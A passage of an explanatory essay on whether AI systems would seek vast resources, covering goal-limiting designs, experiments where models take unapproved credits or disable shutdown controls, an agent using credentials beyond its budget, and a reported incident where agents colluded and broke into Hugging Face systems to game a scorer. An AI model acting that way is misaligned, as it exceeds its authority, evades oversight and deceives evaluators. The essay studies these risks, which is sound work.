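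The motive to keep checking is therefore very weak, and the argument works only if nothing outweighs it. People stop checking the stove because they have other things to do. An AI with several goals would also have a reason to stop, because using all its resources on one goal would leave none for the others. But that reason disappears if it can doubt its success at every goal and has no other use for the resources. Risk can also outweigh the motive. If the AI has to make another million paperclips next year, it shouldn't take Earth apart to recount this year's if that has even a one-in-a-million chance of disrupting production. But an AI that sees people as the main threat to next year's paperclips might find that disempowering them is the best way to make sure production continues.

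The calculation also assumes that another check always helps. Some doubts may be impossible to settle, such as whether the AI's world is a simulation, and the AI has no reason to build equipment that can't reduce them. Astronomical construction would follow only if the next useful check needed a planet's worth of equipment. It's hard to see what a computer that size would find in a count of a million paperclips that a warehouse full of computers would miss. Bostrom's argument shows that limiting the number of paperclips doesn't by itself limit the resources an AI would use, but it gives much less reason to expect an AI with such a goal to dismantle a planet.

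### Settling for good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, while a maximizer looks for the best one. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong gives the example of an agent that values each paperclip at 1 and has a target expected utility of 9. It is satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, because its expected utility is then 9. In the calculation above, a satisficer with a target of 0.999 would stop before the first check.

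The target has to apply to expected utility. If developers instead have the agent maximise a utility capped at ten paperclips, it will keep counting them to become more certain that there are ten. A target can also be too demanding. An AI that must be 99.9999999999% sure of success might need a great deal of equipment to reach that certainty.

A more basic problem is that very different plans can be "good enough". Buying a small factory would meet a target of a million paperclips, and so might converting a continent to paperclip production. A satisficer has no preference between them, so what it does depends on how it searches for plans and selects among the acceptable ones.

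Yudkowsky argues that satisficing is unstable in an agent that can change itself or build other AIs, because building a maximizer is also a way to get a good enough result. A very lazy person, for example, might find that creating a hard-working genie was the laziest option. In the title of his piece, Armstrong states a similar conclusion about a satisficer that can improve itself.

A satisficer might build a maximizer, but it has no reason to prefer that plan to any other that meets the target. If it takes the plan that needs the least effort, it will build a maximizer only when that is easier than doing the job itself. For making a million paperclips, buying a paperclip machine is surely easier. For curing ageing, delegating to a more capable AI might well be the easiest plan, and that AI could carry on after the satisficer's target was met. Satisficing therefore protects most on easy tasks,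 while developers want a superintelligence mainly for hard ones.

Developers could require the agent to choose the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources, counting those used by any AI it builds. But the agent would then be minimising resource use, and its safety would depend on how well they had defined that. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a project that tries to design agents without a utility function. The project starts from the premises that nobody may be able to write an objective that is safe to maximise, and that too few researchers are looking for alternatives.

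### Deadlines and boundaries

Some goals give an AI little use for resources, such as the goal of doing nothing, which Bales and colleagues mention. A short deadline can have a similar effect on a more useful goal, because an AI with ten minutes to finish a task has no time to build a swarm of solar collectors.

The wording of the goal matters, though. Gallow gives the example of an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would delay the milk, so it goes straight to the shop. But after delivering the milk, it might start checking whether it really did, because late milk is better than none. If the goal is instead to deliver the milk within ten minutes, the AI has no reason to check after that, since nothing it does then can affect whether it met the deadline.

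A deadline can still fail in three ways:

- The AI may be able to do great harm before the deadline, if the deadline is long or the AI is very fast.
- It doesn't care what happens afterwards. If the quickest method involves machines that copy themselves, it has no reason to switch them off at the end.
- Developers may want the same thing every year. An AI that values all future years equally has a long horizon again, and may want to protect its production against distant threats.

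Limiting a goal to one region of space is a weaker safeguard. An AI that cares only about the number of paperclips in one warehouse is indifferent to everything outside it, and in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an indifferent agent takes resources from other regions whenever it gains by doing so. The limit helps mainly because the warehouse will eventually be full, after which the AI can use more resources only to check and defend the paperclips.

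Developers might also train AIs to be short-sighted. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes "myopic" training, in which developers never update the system on outcomes beyond a set horizon, so it gets no reward for elaborate plans that succeed only later. The paper cites experiments by Farquhar and co-workers in which combining this approach with approval of each step prevented some multi-step cheating, including in a programming task. These results are evidence about present language models, but they don't show that a system trained this way could never acquire a long-term goal by another route.

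Yudkowsky doubts that training would produce neatly bounded goals by default. He thinks a goal that covers everything the AI knows about is simpler than one with added limits on time, space and effort. This is a judgement about training, and simplicity is a loose guide to what neural networks learn. He also argues that if an AI ended up with a hundred miscellaneous goals, one that always benefited from a little more energy would be enough to make it want the whole Sun. He is right that adding modest goals doesn't cancel an open-ended one. To stop the construction, the modest goals would have to conflict with it and matter enough to the AI to outweigh the open-ended goal.

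### Impatience

If an agent discounts the future, it values a result less the longer it must wait. Moderate discounting does little to discourage projects that take centuries, because the resources in space are so large.

Suppose an AI's utility is proportional to the energy it uses, and it values each year at 90% of the year before. A result 100 years away is then worth about 1/38,000 as much to it as the same result today. The Sun's whole output is about 20 trillion times humanity's 2019 energy use, so the AI would still wait up to about 290 years for one year of that output rather than take one year of humanity's 2019 energy use now. If each day of delay halved a result's value to the AI, it would wait up to about six weeks.

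Very steep discounting would therefore remove the motive to build around the Sun, unless the AI could do it extraordinarily fast. It would also make the AI useless for long projects. Discounting is more effective if extra energy soon stops helping the AI achieve its goal, because then no enormous payoff would make up for the delay.

Impatience might make things worse for people. An impatient AI has less interest in distant galaxies and more in whatever it can use soonest, which for an AI that starts on Earth means Earth's materials. Discounting also doesn't end the search for certainty. A correction made next year has less value than one made today, but it has some, so a check that takes nothing from the AI's other aims still raises expected utility.

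### Penalties on side effects

Another approach subtracts a penalty for changing the world:

Total utility = value of the task − λ × side effects

The designers choose λ, the weight on side effects, and need a baseline to measure those effects against, usually what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Alexander Turner proposed a version that penalises the AI for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. This discourages it from gaining power as well as from breaking things.

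A small penalty would be enough to stop the million-paperclip AI from dismantling Earth. All the checks it could ever make are worth less than 0.001 in total, so a penalty of 0.001 would outweigh them. No fixed penalty is enough for an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, because the paperclips it could make may be worth more than the penalty. The penalty has to grow at least as fast as the gains. Side-effect penalties and limited goals therefore work much better together than either does alone.

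The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a side effect. Curing a disease changes the world enormously, and people want most of those changes. If the baseline is a world in which the AI did nothing, an AI that had cured someone might try to cancel the consequences of the cure to move the world back towards that baseline. Choosing λ is also hard, because a high value might make the AI refuse useful work and a low one might permit disasters. An AI could also keep trying to confirm that its side effects were small, which is another form of Bostrom's problem.

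A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggests telling the AI to make ten paperclips without killing anyone or disturbing the world. If it can't understand the second part, the commenter argues, there is no reason to think it could understand the first. This is a good answer to the idea that a superintelligence would misread plain instructions, but Bostrom worries about an AI that understands what people meant and has a different goal. A penalty restrains that AI only if developers can make it part of the AI's goal. Thorstad's safeguards have the same weakness.

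### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise way to optimise less. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, includes her example of an AI told to make money on the stock market. A maximizer would have no regard for whether it caused a crash. A quantilizer works differently:

1. It starts from a base distribution P, which gives the probability of each plan. P might describe what a competent person would do.
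2. It ranks the plans by expected utility.
3. It keeps the best fraction *q* of the probability, say the top 1%, and picks at random from those plans in proportion to P.

Ignoring ties at the cut-off, a plan in the top group has a probability of P(*x*)/*q*, and any other plan has a probability of zero. So no plan is more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under P. If *q* is 1%, and people would choose a catastrophic plan once in a billion times, the quantilizer chooses one at most once in ten million. This limit follows from the definition, so it holds even if the AI's utility function is badly wrong.

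*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. A maximizer with the wrong measure of quality might choose the rotten one every time.

The guarantee is only as good as P. If P consists of 1,000 equally likely plans and *q* is 1%, the quantilizer picks one of the top ten at random. If just one of the thousand would take Earth apart, and the AI ranks it in the top ten, that plan has a 10% chance of being chosen. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from, which is especially hard to answer for tasks no person has ever done. P would contain almost no workable plans for such tasks, so a quantilizer that stays close to human behaviour would usually fail at them. Reducing *q* makes it more capable, but also more like a maximizer.

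Small risks can also accumulate. If each decision independently carries the one-in-ten-million risk above, ten million decisions carry about a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. Steps that each look ordinary can also add up to a plan that no person would choose. Developers can apply the method to whole plans instead of single steps, but then they need a trustworthy distribution over plans.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the theorems about counting possible goals to other decision rules, including quantilizers. Choosing less than the best plan therefore doesn't exempt an AI from those theorems. But the extended theorems have the same weaknesses as the counting approach, and they don't remove the 1/*q* limit where catastrophic plans are rare under P.

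Commercial pressure may be a bigger obstacle. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that limiting how much an agent optimises would significantly reduce its performance, because the limit would restrict all of its planning, harmless or not, and concludes that the gain in safety would probably not justify the lost performance.

### AIs that gain little from extra resources

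Some of the most detailed recent work keeps the maximizer and changes what it values. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. Its preferred utility function for an AI with wealth *w* is:

u(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*)

This approaches 1 without reaching it, and α sets how quickly extra money loses its value. With α at 0.01 per dollar, $394 gives a utility of 0.98. Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe, and that people are 51% likely to keep a promise to pay it $394. Rebellion has an expected utility of 0.50 and the promise has very slightly more, so the AI accepts the promise. A paperclip maximizer that values every unit of resources equally would want more than half the universe in exchange for not rebelling.

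Forethought argues that an AI would have no reason to abandon these preferences on reflection. It would still maximise expected utility, so the usual ways of exploiting incoherent agents wouldn't work on it. This answers Yudkowsky's worry about stability better than satisficing does. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter says quantilizers are similar in spirit but involve a different type of risk aversion.

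However, this AI still prefers more resources to fewer, and holds back only because a rebellion might fail. Forethought says the deal works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. The argument about astronomical construction concerns an AI that people certainly could not stop. Such an AI would rebel, so the proposal does little to restrain it directly. The proposal might still prevent that situation if weaker AIs accepted payment to reveal that they were misaligned or to help make later systems safe.

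Forethought also considers a motive similar to Bostrom's search for certainty. A risk-averse AI that cares about paperclips might want control of the world to protect paperclip production from unpredictable events. Forethought calculates that this motive is very small and that slightly higher pay outweighs it. An AI that is risk-averse about human welfare itself is more disturbing, because it might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of an even worse future. Forethought therefore advises developers not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of simply maximising welfare.

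Some evidence suggests that training can produce the trait. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training on a described character made models with 9 to 31 billion parameters risk-averse in situations unlike those in training. The paper does not settle whether the models' preferences are coherent enough for anyone to buy their cooperation.

Larger models already show a milder form of this risk aversion. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% of a gamble's expected value to avoid risk at the lowest stakes, and about 15% when the stakes reached $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%. Two smaller open-weight models stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. The direction is encouraging, but these percentages are far below those of an AI that takes $394 over an even chance at the universe, which gives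 up almost all of the gamble's expected value.

### One ambitious AI among many

Even if most AIs had limited goals, one with an open-ended goal might be enough for the building to go ahead. If there were 100 superintelligences, each with an independent 1% chance of having such a goal, the chance that at least one had it would be about 63%. If they were all copies of one system, the chance might be close to 1%, since they would probably have the same goals. The real figure depends on how similar the AIs are, which nobody knows.

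Yudkowsky expects developers to keep going until they build an ambitious AI. If OpenAI's AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would count that as a failure and build another. He thinks an easygoing AI is never the most profitable kind, so superintelligences won't all be easygoing unless someone makes that happen. Profit does favour AIs that work hard, but companies also want AIs that stop when told to, so the profit motive doesn't clearly favour goals without limits.

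The other AIs might stop the ambitious one. An AI that wants only to keep its million paperclips has good reason to stop another from melting them down. To do so, it may need factories, energy and weapons comparable to its rival's, so a modest goal could still lead to a large build-up. The modest AIs have the best chance if they act while the ambitious one is still weak. If they wait until it controls much more energy than they do, their limited goals no longer protect anyone. Competition could also erode those limits. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* describes one possible outcome in which conflict uses up all the surplus and the most efficient self-replicators consume space.

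## What present AI systems do when more resources would help

Researchers can test whether an AI takes a few hundred credits that belong to someone else, though they can't test it with resources on the scale of a planet. These small tests are relevant to the tenacity argument, which holds that training on difficult tasks teaches an AI to get past obstacles.

### Experiments with small temptations

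In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten language models seven computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was about to slow down because its budget had run short. The model could cut back services and request an extension, or it could take credits from another team without finance's required approval. In other tasks, the shortcut was to use an account with more privileges or to disable the controls that would shut a machine down. Software checked what the model had done, so the score didn't depend on what the model reported.

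Each model tried each task three times under each of eight conditions, for 210 attempts per condition. The models took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 attempts (5.1%), but the rate varied widely between conditions.

| Condition | Attempts with the shortcut |
| --- | --- |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| The same, but with critical stakes | 1.9% |
| Rules on the shortcut vague | 6.7% |
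| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

The two rows for a permitted shortcut are the most relevant to instrumental convergence, because permission was the same in both and the models took the shortcut far more often when it helped. Of the 86 cases, 18 come from these rows, where the shortcut was allowed, so 5.1% is not a rate of disobedience.

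Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. When the official route was blocked and the budget was 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and noted that finance could reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Most of the models that took a shortcut had tried the official route first. In a small follow-up, the Gemini models' shortcut rate on blocked tasks fell from 13 in 18 to 4 in 18 when they were given an approved way to report being stuck. A reminder of the policy worked equally well.

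*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models as administrators of a Linux computer. It defined power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what a task required. An AI judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with it on 40, about 1.4% of all tasks. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often misread a visible list of future tasks as permission to start on them. Resource acquisition, which included collecting unnecessary data as well as hoarding, had an average score of 0.87% before human correction. The judge flagged every run in which a model had instructions to seek power, so it could at least spot obvious cases.

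Warning the models that they would be terminated for poor results did not raise the overall rate of power-seeking, but task difficulty apparently did. The judge flagged 1% of tasks that took a model five turns or fewer, and 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20. Extra turns could come from misbehaviour as well as from difficulty, but the pattern matches the effect of blocking the official route in the other study. Grok 4 Fast also fits the pattern, since it usually gave up on difficult tasks after four or five turns and never completed more than 43% of its tasks in any condition.

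These results give the tenacity argument some support, since models overstep more when they are stuck. They also show that a model can be persistent while rarely overstepping. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks in *SysAdmin*, between 75% and 81%, with a corrected power-seeking rate of about 1%. When it showed concern about termination, it mostly went back to fix tasks it had failed earlier, and said so openly.

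### Why motives are hard to read

Researchers can also ask models what they prefer. *Utility Engineering* (2025) computes utilities from models' answers and concludes that language models have coherent value systems that do more than parrot biases in their training data. If that is right, expected utility may describe present models better than critics of the coherence arguments would expect. But what models say is weak evidence of what they would do, as with Thorstad's question to GPT-4o about curing cancer. *Stated values, revealed habits*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends thinking of models' tendencies as habits, because words like "preferences" and "values" can mislead.

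An AI's behavior can be hard to interpret too. In *SysAdmin*, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to obey 60% to 70% of genuine security alerts that told it to abandon its task, even though they carried the correct code. Its stated reason was that the alerts came through the user's channel, so an impostor might have sent them, but the refusals alone look like resistance to control. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who made a similar criticism of earlier work, arguing that apparent self-preservation might result from conflicting instructions.

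Yufei He and co-workers tested for instrumental goals more directly in a 2025 study named after the paperclip maximiser. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues classify that test as narrow and say it mixes what models can do with what they are inclined to do. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, acknowledges the broader criticism that researchers find worrying behaviour by searching for it, so nobody knows how common it is in ordinary use.

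Whether influence is useful to an agent is easier to measure than whether the agent wants it. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measured how much agents' actions affected future states in text games, on websites and in tasks with software tools. Agents with more influence tended to perform better. This supports the modest claim, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization, that power helps with many goals, but it doesn't show that the agents pursued influence because it would help them.

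### Agents that exceeded their authority

Incidents lack the controls of an experiment, but they can show what agents do when nobody has prepared a temptation for them. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a very small one that occurred during tests of AI agents that do AI research. Claude Opus 5 had a limited budget for outside services and was allowed to learn from only one model, itself. In one run it found credentials meant for running the agent, used them to send requests to about 14 models, and checked that its balance had not changed. A monitoring system detected this, and the researchers stopped the run after 15 successful requests worth about six cents. This was resource acquisition in the plain sense, since the agent was getting computing power outside its budget. It is unknown how much it would have taken if nobody had stopped it.

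The largest incident took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises, some of which were impossible by mistake. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and many of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were running with reduced safeguards, and an internal research model was mainly responsible. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour to May and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security.

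METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' reasoning together with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the shared message board and about 700 joined the intrusion. The main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, so that the agents could make a failed exercise look like a success. METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and counted every motive that each agent expressed:

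- 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it.
- 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts.
- 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly.
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, but it found strong evidence that agents often knew they were going beyond their assignment. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

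The agents already had answers that would have earned full marks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They put enormous effort into getting past this check, which OpenAI had not implemented. This is a little like Bostrom's AI that keeps recounting its million paperclips, although these agents were worried about a specific and fairly plausible obstacle. At least one of them also considered whether going further was worth the risk, like the AI that stops after three checks. It dropped the idea of an additional trick after estimating that the trick would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk above 20%.

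The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials are the closest thing here to instrumental convergence. Some agents reasoned that general capabilities would be useful to the whole group, whatever each member's task. But one important coordinator apparently lost interest in the intrusion once its helpers found nothing relevant to the exercises. Other agents risked their own chance of success to gather information for the rest, which would be surprising if each agent wanted to survive and accumulate resources. This isn't especially reassuring for humans, because a group of AIs can accumulate resources even if its members are generous to one another.

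It's unclear what the agents would have gone on to do. Many of them, including the main coordinators of the intrusion, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group shut them down. OpenAI and METR had also agreed that the investigation would not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

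### Appetite and opportunity

In these cases, agents exceeded their authority to finish a task. None of the evidence shows a lasting wish to accumulate resources. The models in *Instrumental Choices* almost never took a shortcut that was permitted but useless, and the agents in the July incident gathered access mainly because they thought it would help them pass a test.

One of METR's investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last one. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation: the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found it useful to communicate, hide information and influence the evaluator. Both could be right. An AI that takes resources only to finish its task is safe if it needs little and then stops. But if its task has no end, like calculating the digits of pi, it could try to use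 the whole Sun without valuing energy for its own sake. The July incident is therefore a reason to worry about giving persistent agents open-ended goals, but it is weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would have such a goal.

Good behaviour in these tests is also limited evidence, because no agent had the opportunity to gain much. A person who has never had access to a company's accounts hasn't shown that they wouldn't embezzle. Tarsney expects power-seeking to be most predictable in agents that have a good chance of nearly absolute power, and present systems are nowhere near that position. Even for small temptations, the tests could have missed rare failures. Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in 168 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8% at 95% confidence, if the attempts were independent. That limit applies only to tasks like the ones in the study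 and can't be extended to a choice with a star at stake.

Still, a clean record should be some evidence that a model won't hoard resources. Suppose someone thinks a model is as likely as not to hoard them if it has a real chance to. If a hoarder would give itself away in small tests 10% of the time, and other models never would, a clean result lowers the probability of hoarding from 50% to about 47%. If a hoarder would give itself away 90% of the time, the probability falls to about 9%. People probably disagree about how reassuring the experiments are mostly because they assume different detection rates, and nobody has measured the real one. A capable AI that recognised a test, or that saw no point in risking exposure for 500 credits, would be hard to detect.

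### A more informative experiment

The most useful test would separate wanting resources for a task from wanting them in general. Researchers could give an agent a long series of unrelated jobs in a simulated company, with spare computing power and money within reach. The test would need several features that present studies lack or include only in part:

1. Some jobs would end completely, with the agent told that it had succeeded and that no more work was coming. An agent that only wanted to finish would have no reason to take more or to keep what it had.
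2. The amount on offer would range from a few credits to more than the rest of the company owned. This would show whether the agent's appetite levelled off, as it would for an AI with the risk-averse utility function that Forethought proposes.
3. Taking resources would sometimes harm simulated people, by amounts that the researchers could vary. They could then estimate how much harm the agent would accept for each extra unit, which is the value that the theorems about instrumental convergence leave open.
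4. The agent would always have an honest way to report that it was stuck, so that blocked work didn't force a choice between cheating and failing.

Researchers would also have to find out why an agent took the resources it did. Aditya and Gerson point out in *Why did my model do that?* that a coding agent that puts a bug in the software monitoring it might be scheming or just confused, and that the remedy would be different. In a companion piece, *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, they warn that a test can be contrived in many ways. *Model Incrimination* recommends starting with a list of possible causes. For hoarding, these might include a misread instruction, a habit learned in training and a plan to use the resources later. Changing the instructions, or removing any later use for the resources, would help distinguish these causes.

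Developers could run the same test on a model before and after training it on long, difficult tasks. If only the later version kept taking resources after its work was done, that would be direct evidence that training for persistence can create a more general tendency to acquire resources. Real incidents could provide similar evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have gone further.

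## What could be built around the Sun, and how fast

If an AI wanted all the energy the Sun gives off, physics and engineering would determine whether it could capture that energy, and how soon. The most detailed estimate is *Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They calculate that automated machines could take Mercury apart in 31 years and build a Dyson swarm from it. Six hours of sunlight would then be enough to launch small probes towards every galaxy within their reach. Armstrong and Sandberg were writing about humans and aliens, and used the result to argue that the absence of visible aliens is more puzzling than people had thought, but the same physics would apply to an AI.

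Their method is "exploratory engineering", the study of machines that nobody can build yet but that known physics allows. They assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce any process found in nature and automate any task they can do. Cells and plants copy themselves, so the first assumption implies that people will be able to build self-replicating machines. The second implies that those machines can build more machines without human labor, so the size of a project stops being an obstacle. NASA had a design for a self-replicating lunar factory in 1980, but nobody has built a factory that can make all its own parts from raw rock.

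Armstrong and Sandberg admit that showing a machine is compatible with physics is much easier than saying when anyone could build it. They treat replicators and AI as plausible "over the next few millennia". The 31 years starts when the first machines are working on Mercury. It doesn't include the time a superintelligence would need to design them and get them there, and any estimate of that time is a guess.

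### The feedback between collectors and mining

Wright (2020) shows why Dyson was right to reject a solid shell. The Sun's pulls on different parts of the shell would cancel out, so nothing would keep it centred. It could drift into the Sun, and it would also buckle. Collectors on separate orbits avoid both problems and don't need to be strong.

Armstrong and Sandberg put the collectors at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, where a complete sphere would have an area of 4.2 × 10^22 square metres. Half of Mercury's mass spread over that area comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They then make five assumptions about the work:

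1. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. A third of the sunlight that falls on the collectors reaches the mining operation as usable power.
3. A tenth of that power lifts material into space, perhaps with mass drivers, which are electromagnetic catapults. Each kilogram takes about 9 million joules.
4. Half of the material is suitable for collectors.
5. Turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.

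Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,100 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of solar collectors provides about 3 gigawatts of usable power. A tenth of that power can lift 34 kilograms of rock off Mercury every second. In five years, that is enough material for about 680 square kilometres of new collectors, each of which can then power the lifting of material for another 680. Armstrong and Sandberg find that Mercury would be completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the final four years. The last collectors would reach their orbits about five years later.

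They don't state a doubling time, but their figures imply one. Usable power grows from 3 gigawatts to around 10^24 watts by the time the last rock leaves. That is about 48 doublings, or one every eight months. Keeping the 48 doublings and changing only their length gives very different results:

| Doubling time | Time to dismantle Mercury |
| --- | --- |
| 1 month | 4 years |
| 6 months | 24 years |
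| 8 months (implied by the paper) | about 31 years |
| 2 years | 96 years |
| 5 years | 240 years |
| 35 years (an economy growing 2% a year) | about 1,700 years |

The process takes decades because of the five-year delay between lifting rock and having working collectors, not because of a lack of energy. Without the delay, each square kilometre of collector would supply enough energy to build another in under three days. Armstrong and Sandberg meant the delay to be cautious, since Mercury orbits the Sun in 88 days. To double its collectors every month at the same efficiencies, a builder would have to turn rock into working collectors within about four months.

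The other assumptions matter much less. If lifting material took ten times as much energy, the doubling time would rise only to about 13 months. Starting with a single square metre of panels would add 20 doublings, or about 13 years. The estimate therefore depends mainly on a judgement about how quickly a fully automated industry could copy itself in space, and errors in the physics would change it little.

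A project with less ambitious machinery would begin much more slowly. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) describes a small swarm made from material mined on Mars. Its plan allows four years to set up the first equipment, and about fifty years from the first spacecraft until the collectors match Earth's 2019 power use. Reaching the Sun's whole output would then take another 44 doublings.

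### The heat problem

The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, points out a serious problem with the final years of the Mercury plan. The planet's gravitational binding energy, meaning the energy it takes to pull all of it apart against its own gravity, is 1.8 × 10^30 joules. The Sun gives off that much in about 80 minutes, so energy is plentiful. But much of the power sent to Mercury would turn into heat, and a planet in space can lose heat only by radiating it. A surface of area *A* at temperature *T* radiates at most:

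P = σ*A*T⁴

Here σ is the constant 5.67 × 10^−8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and Mercury's surface area is 7.4 × 10^13 square metres. If the planet received the Sun's whole output as heat, its temperature would settle near 97,000 K.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan never sends that much power to Mercury. Most of the collectors are still in production when the last rock leaves, so the peak is around 10^24 watts, less than 1% of the Sun's output. But temperature depends on only the fourth root of the power, so the surface would still have to be hotter than 20,000 K, far too hot for any solid to survive.

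The heat Mercury's surface can radiate limits how fast the planet can be dismantled. At 2,000 K, roughly the temperature at which Mercury's rock and iron melt, each square metre radiates about 900,000 watts and the whole surface radiates 6.7 × 10^19 watts. If one joule goes into lifting material for every joule that ends up as heat, supplying the planet's full binding energy takes about 850 years.

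| Surface temperature | Heat radiated (watts) | Time to supply the binding energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10^18 | 14,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 6.7 × 10^19 | 850 years |
| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10^20 | 170 years |
| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10^21 | 53 years |

The last row is close to the highest melting point of any known material, so it is more of a theoretical limit than a plan. The times in the table are also optimistic for two reasons. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the power lifts material, and if all the rest became heat at the surface, every time would be nine times longer. The planet also has less surface to radiate from as it shrinks, which lengthens the times by another two-thirds for a planet of uniform density.

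Machinery on the surface therefore can't dismantle the whole of Mercury in 31 years. This limit depends on well-established physics, and greater intelligence would not change it. But it applies only to a builder that works on the surface and wants the whole planet.

### Ways around the heat

The best reply is that a swarm doesn't need half of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves expect the collectors to be mostly film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held by stiffer struts. Iron film that thick would weigh about 8 grams per square metre, so enough to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance would have only 0.1% of Mercury's mass, not counting the struts and the engines that turn sunlight into useful power.

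Thequantummilkman shows that removing a small fraction of a planet takes about five-thirds of that fraction of its binding energy. If half of the rock is usable, the builder has to lift 0.2% of Mercury to make the film. At a surface temperature of 2,000 K, this would take about three years if half the power went into lifting, or about 25 years at Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiency. Struts and engines might make the swarm ten times heavier, which would raise these times to about 28 and 250 years. So the heat objection doesn't rule out building a swarm within a human lifetime, but doing so would require very light collectors or unusually efficient machinery.

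Mining asteroids is another way to get around the limit. For bodies of equal density, binding energy grows with the fifth power of the radius and surface area with the square, so the time needed to dismantle a body at a fixed temperature grows with the cube. A body with a tenth of Mercury's radius would take a thousandth of the time, under a year instead of 850 years. A builder could also work on many asteroids at once. The asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass, but that is about seven times the mass of the film.

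In a later online discussion, Sandberg also said he had come to prefer a swarm of lightweight foil, which would spare Mercury and use only the biggest asteroids. He agreed that waste heat could slow concentrated mining and saw this as another reason to spread the work across the asteroid belt. He was more worried about deciding how many machines of each kind to build at each moment, a problem that no published calculation seems to have solved. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly suggests that Mercury is unlikely to be dismantled, based on a re-run of the model with asteroids, refining costs and different construction times. That version is unpublished, so nobody else can check it.

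Some other replies are weaker:

- Large radiators could carry heat away from the surface. To handle 10^24 watts at 2,000 K, they would need about 15,000 times Mercury's surface area. Physics allows this, but it would be a huge construction project in its own right.
- The builder could store heat inside the planet. Rock conducts heat so slowly that most of it would stay near the surface.
- The builder could boil the planet with mirrors and collect the vapour. Thequantummilkman calculates that iron atoms at 97,000 K would exceed Mercury's escape velocity. However, mirrors can't heat anything above the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,800 K, where iron atoms move at only about a third of escape velocity on average. A builder could go hotter by converting sunlight to electricity first, but it would need an enormous swarm already.

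The heat limit matters more for larger planets. In his blog post *Likely not even a microDyson*, Sandberg estimates that the other rocky planets would take little longer to dismantle than Mercury, and the gas giants a few centuries. That may be right if energy and manufacturing are the only limits, but Earth's surface at 2,000 K would take more than 15,000 years to radiate as much heat as the planet's binding energy. Dyson's original proposal would need a lot of energy even without the heat limit. According to Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere*, he estimated that taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would use about 800 years of the Sun's total output.

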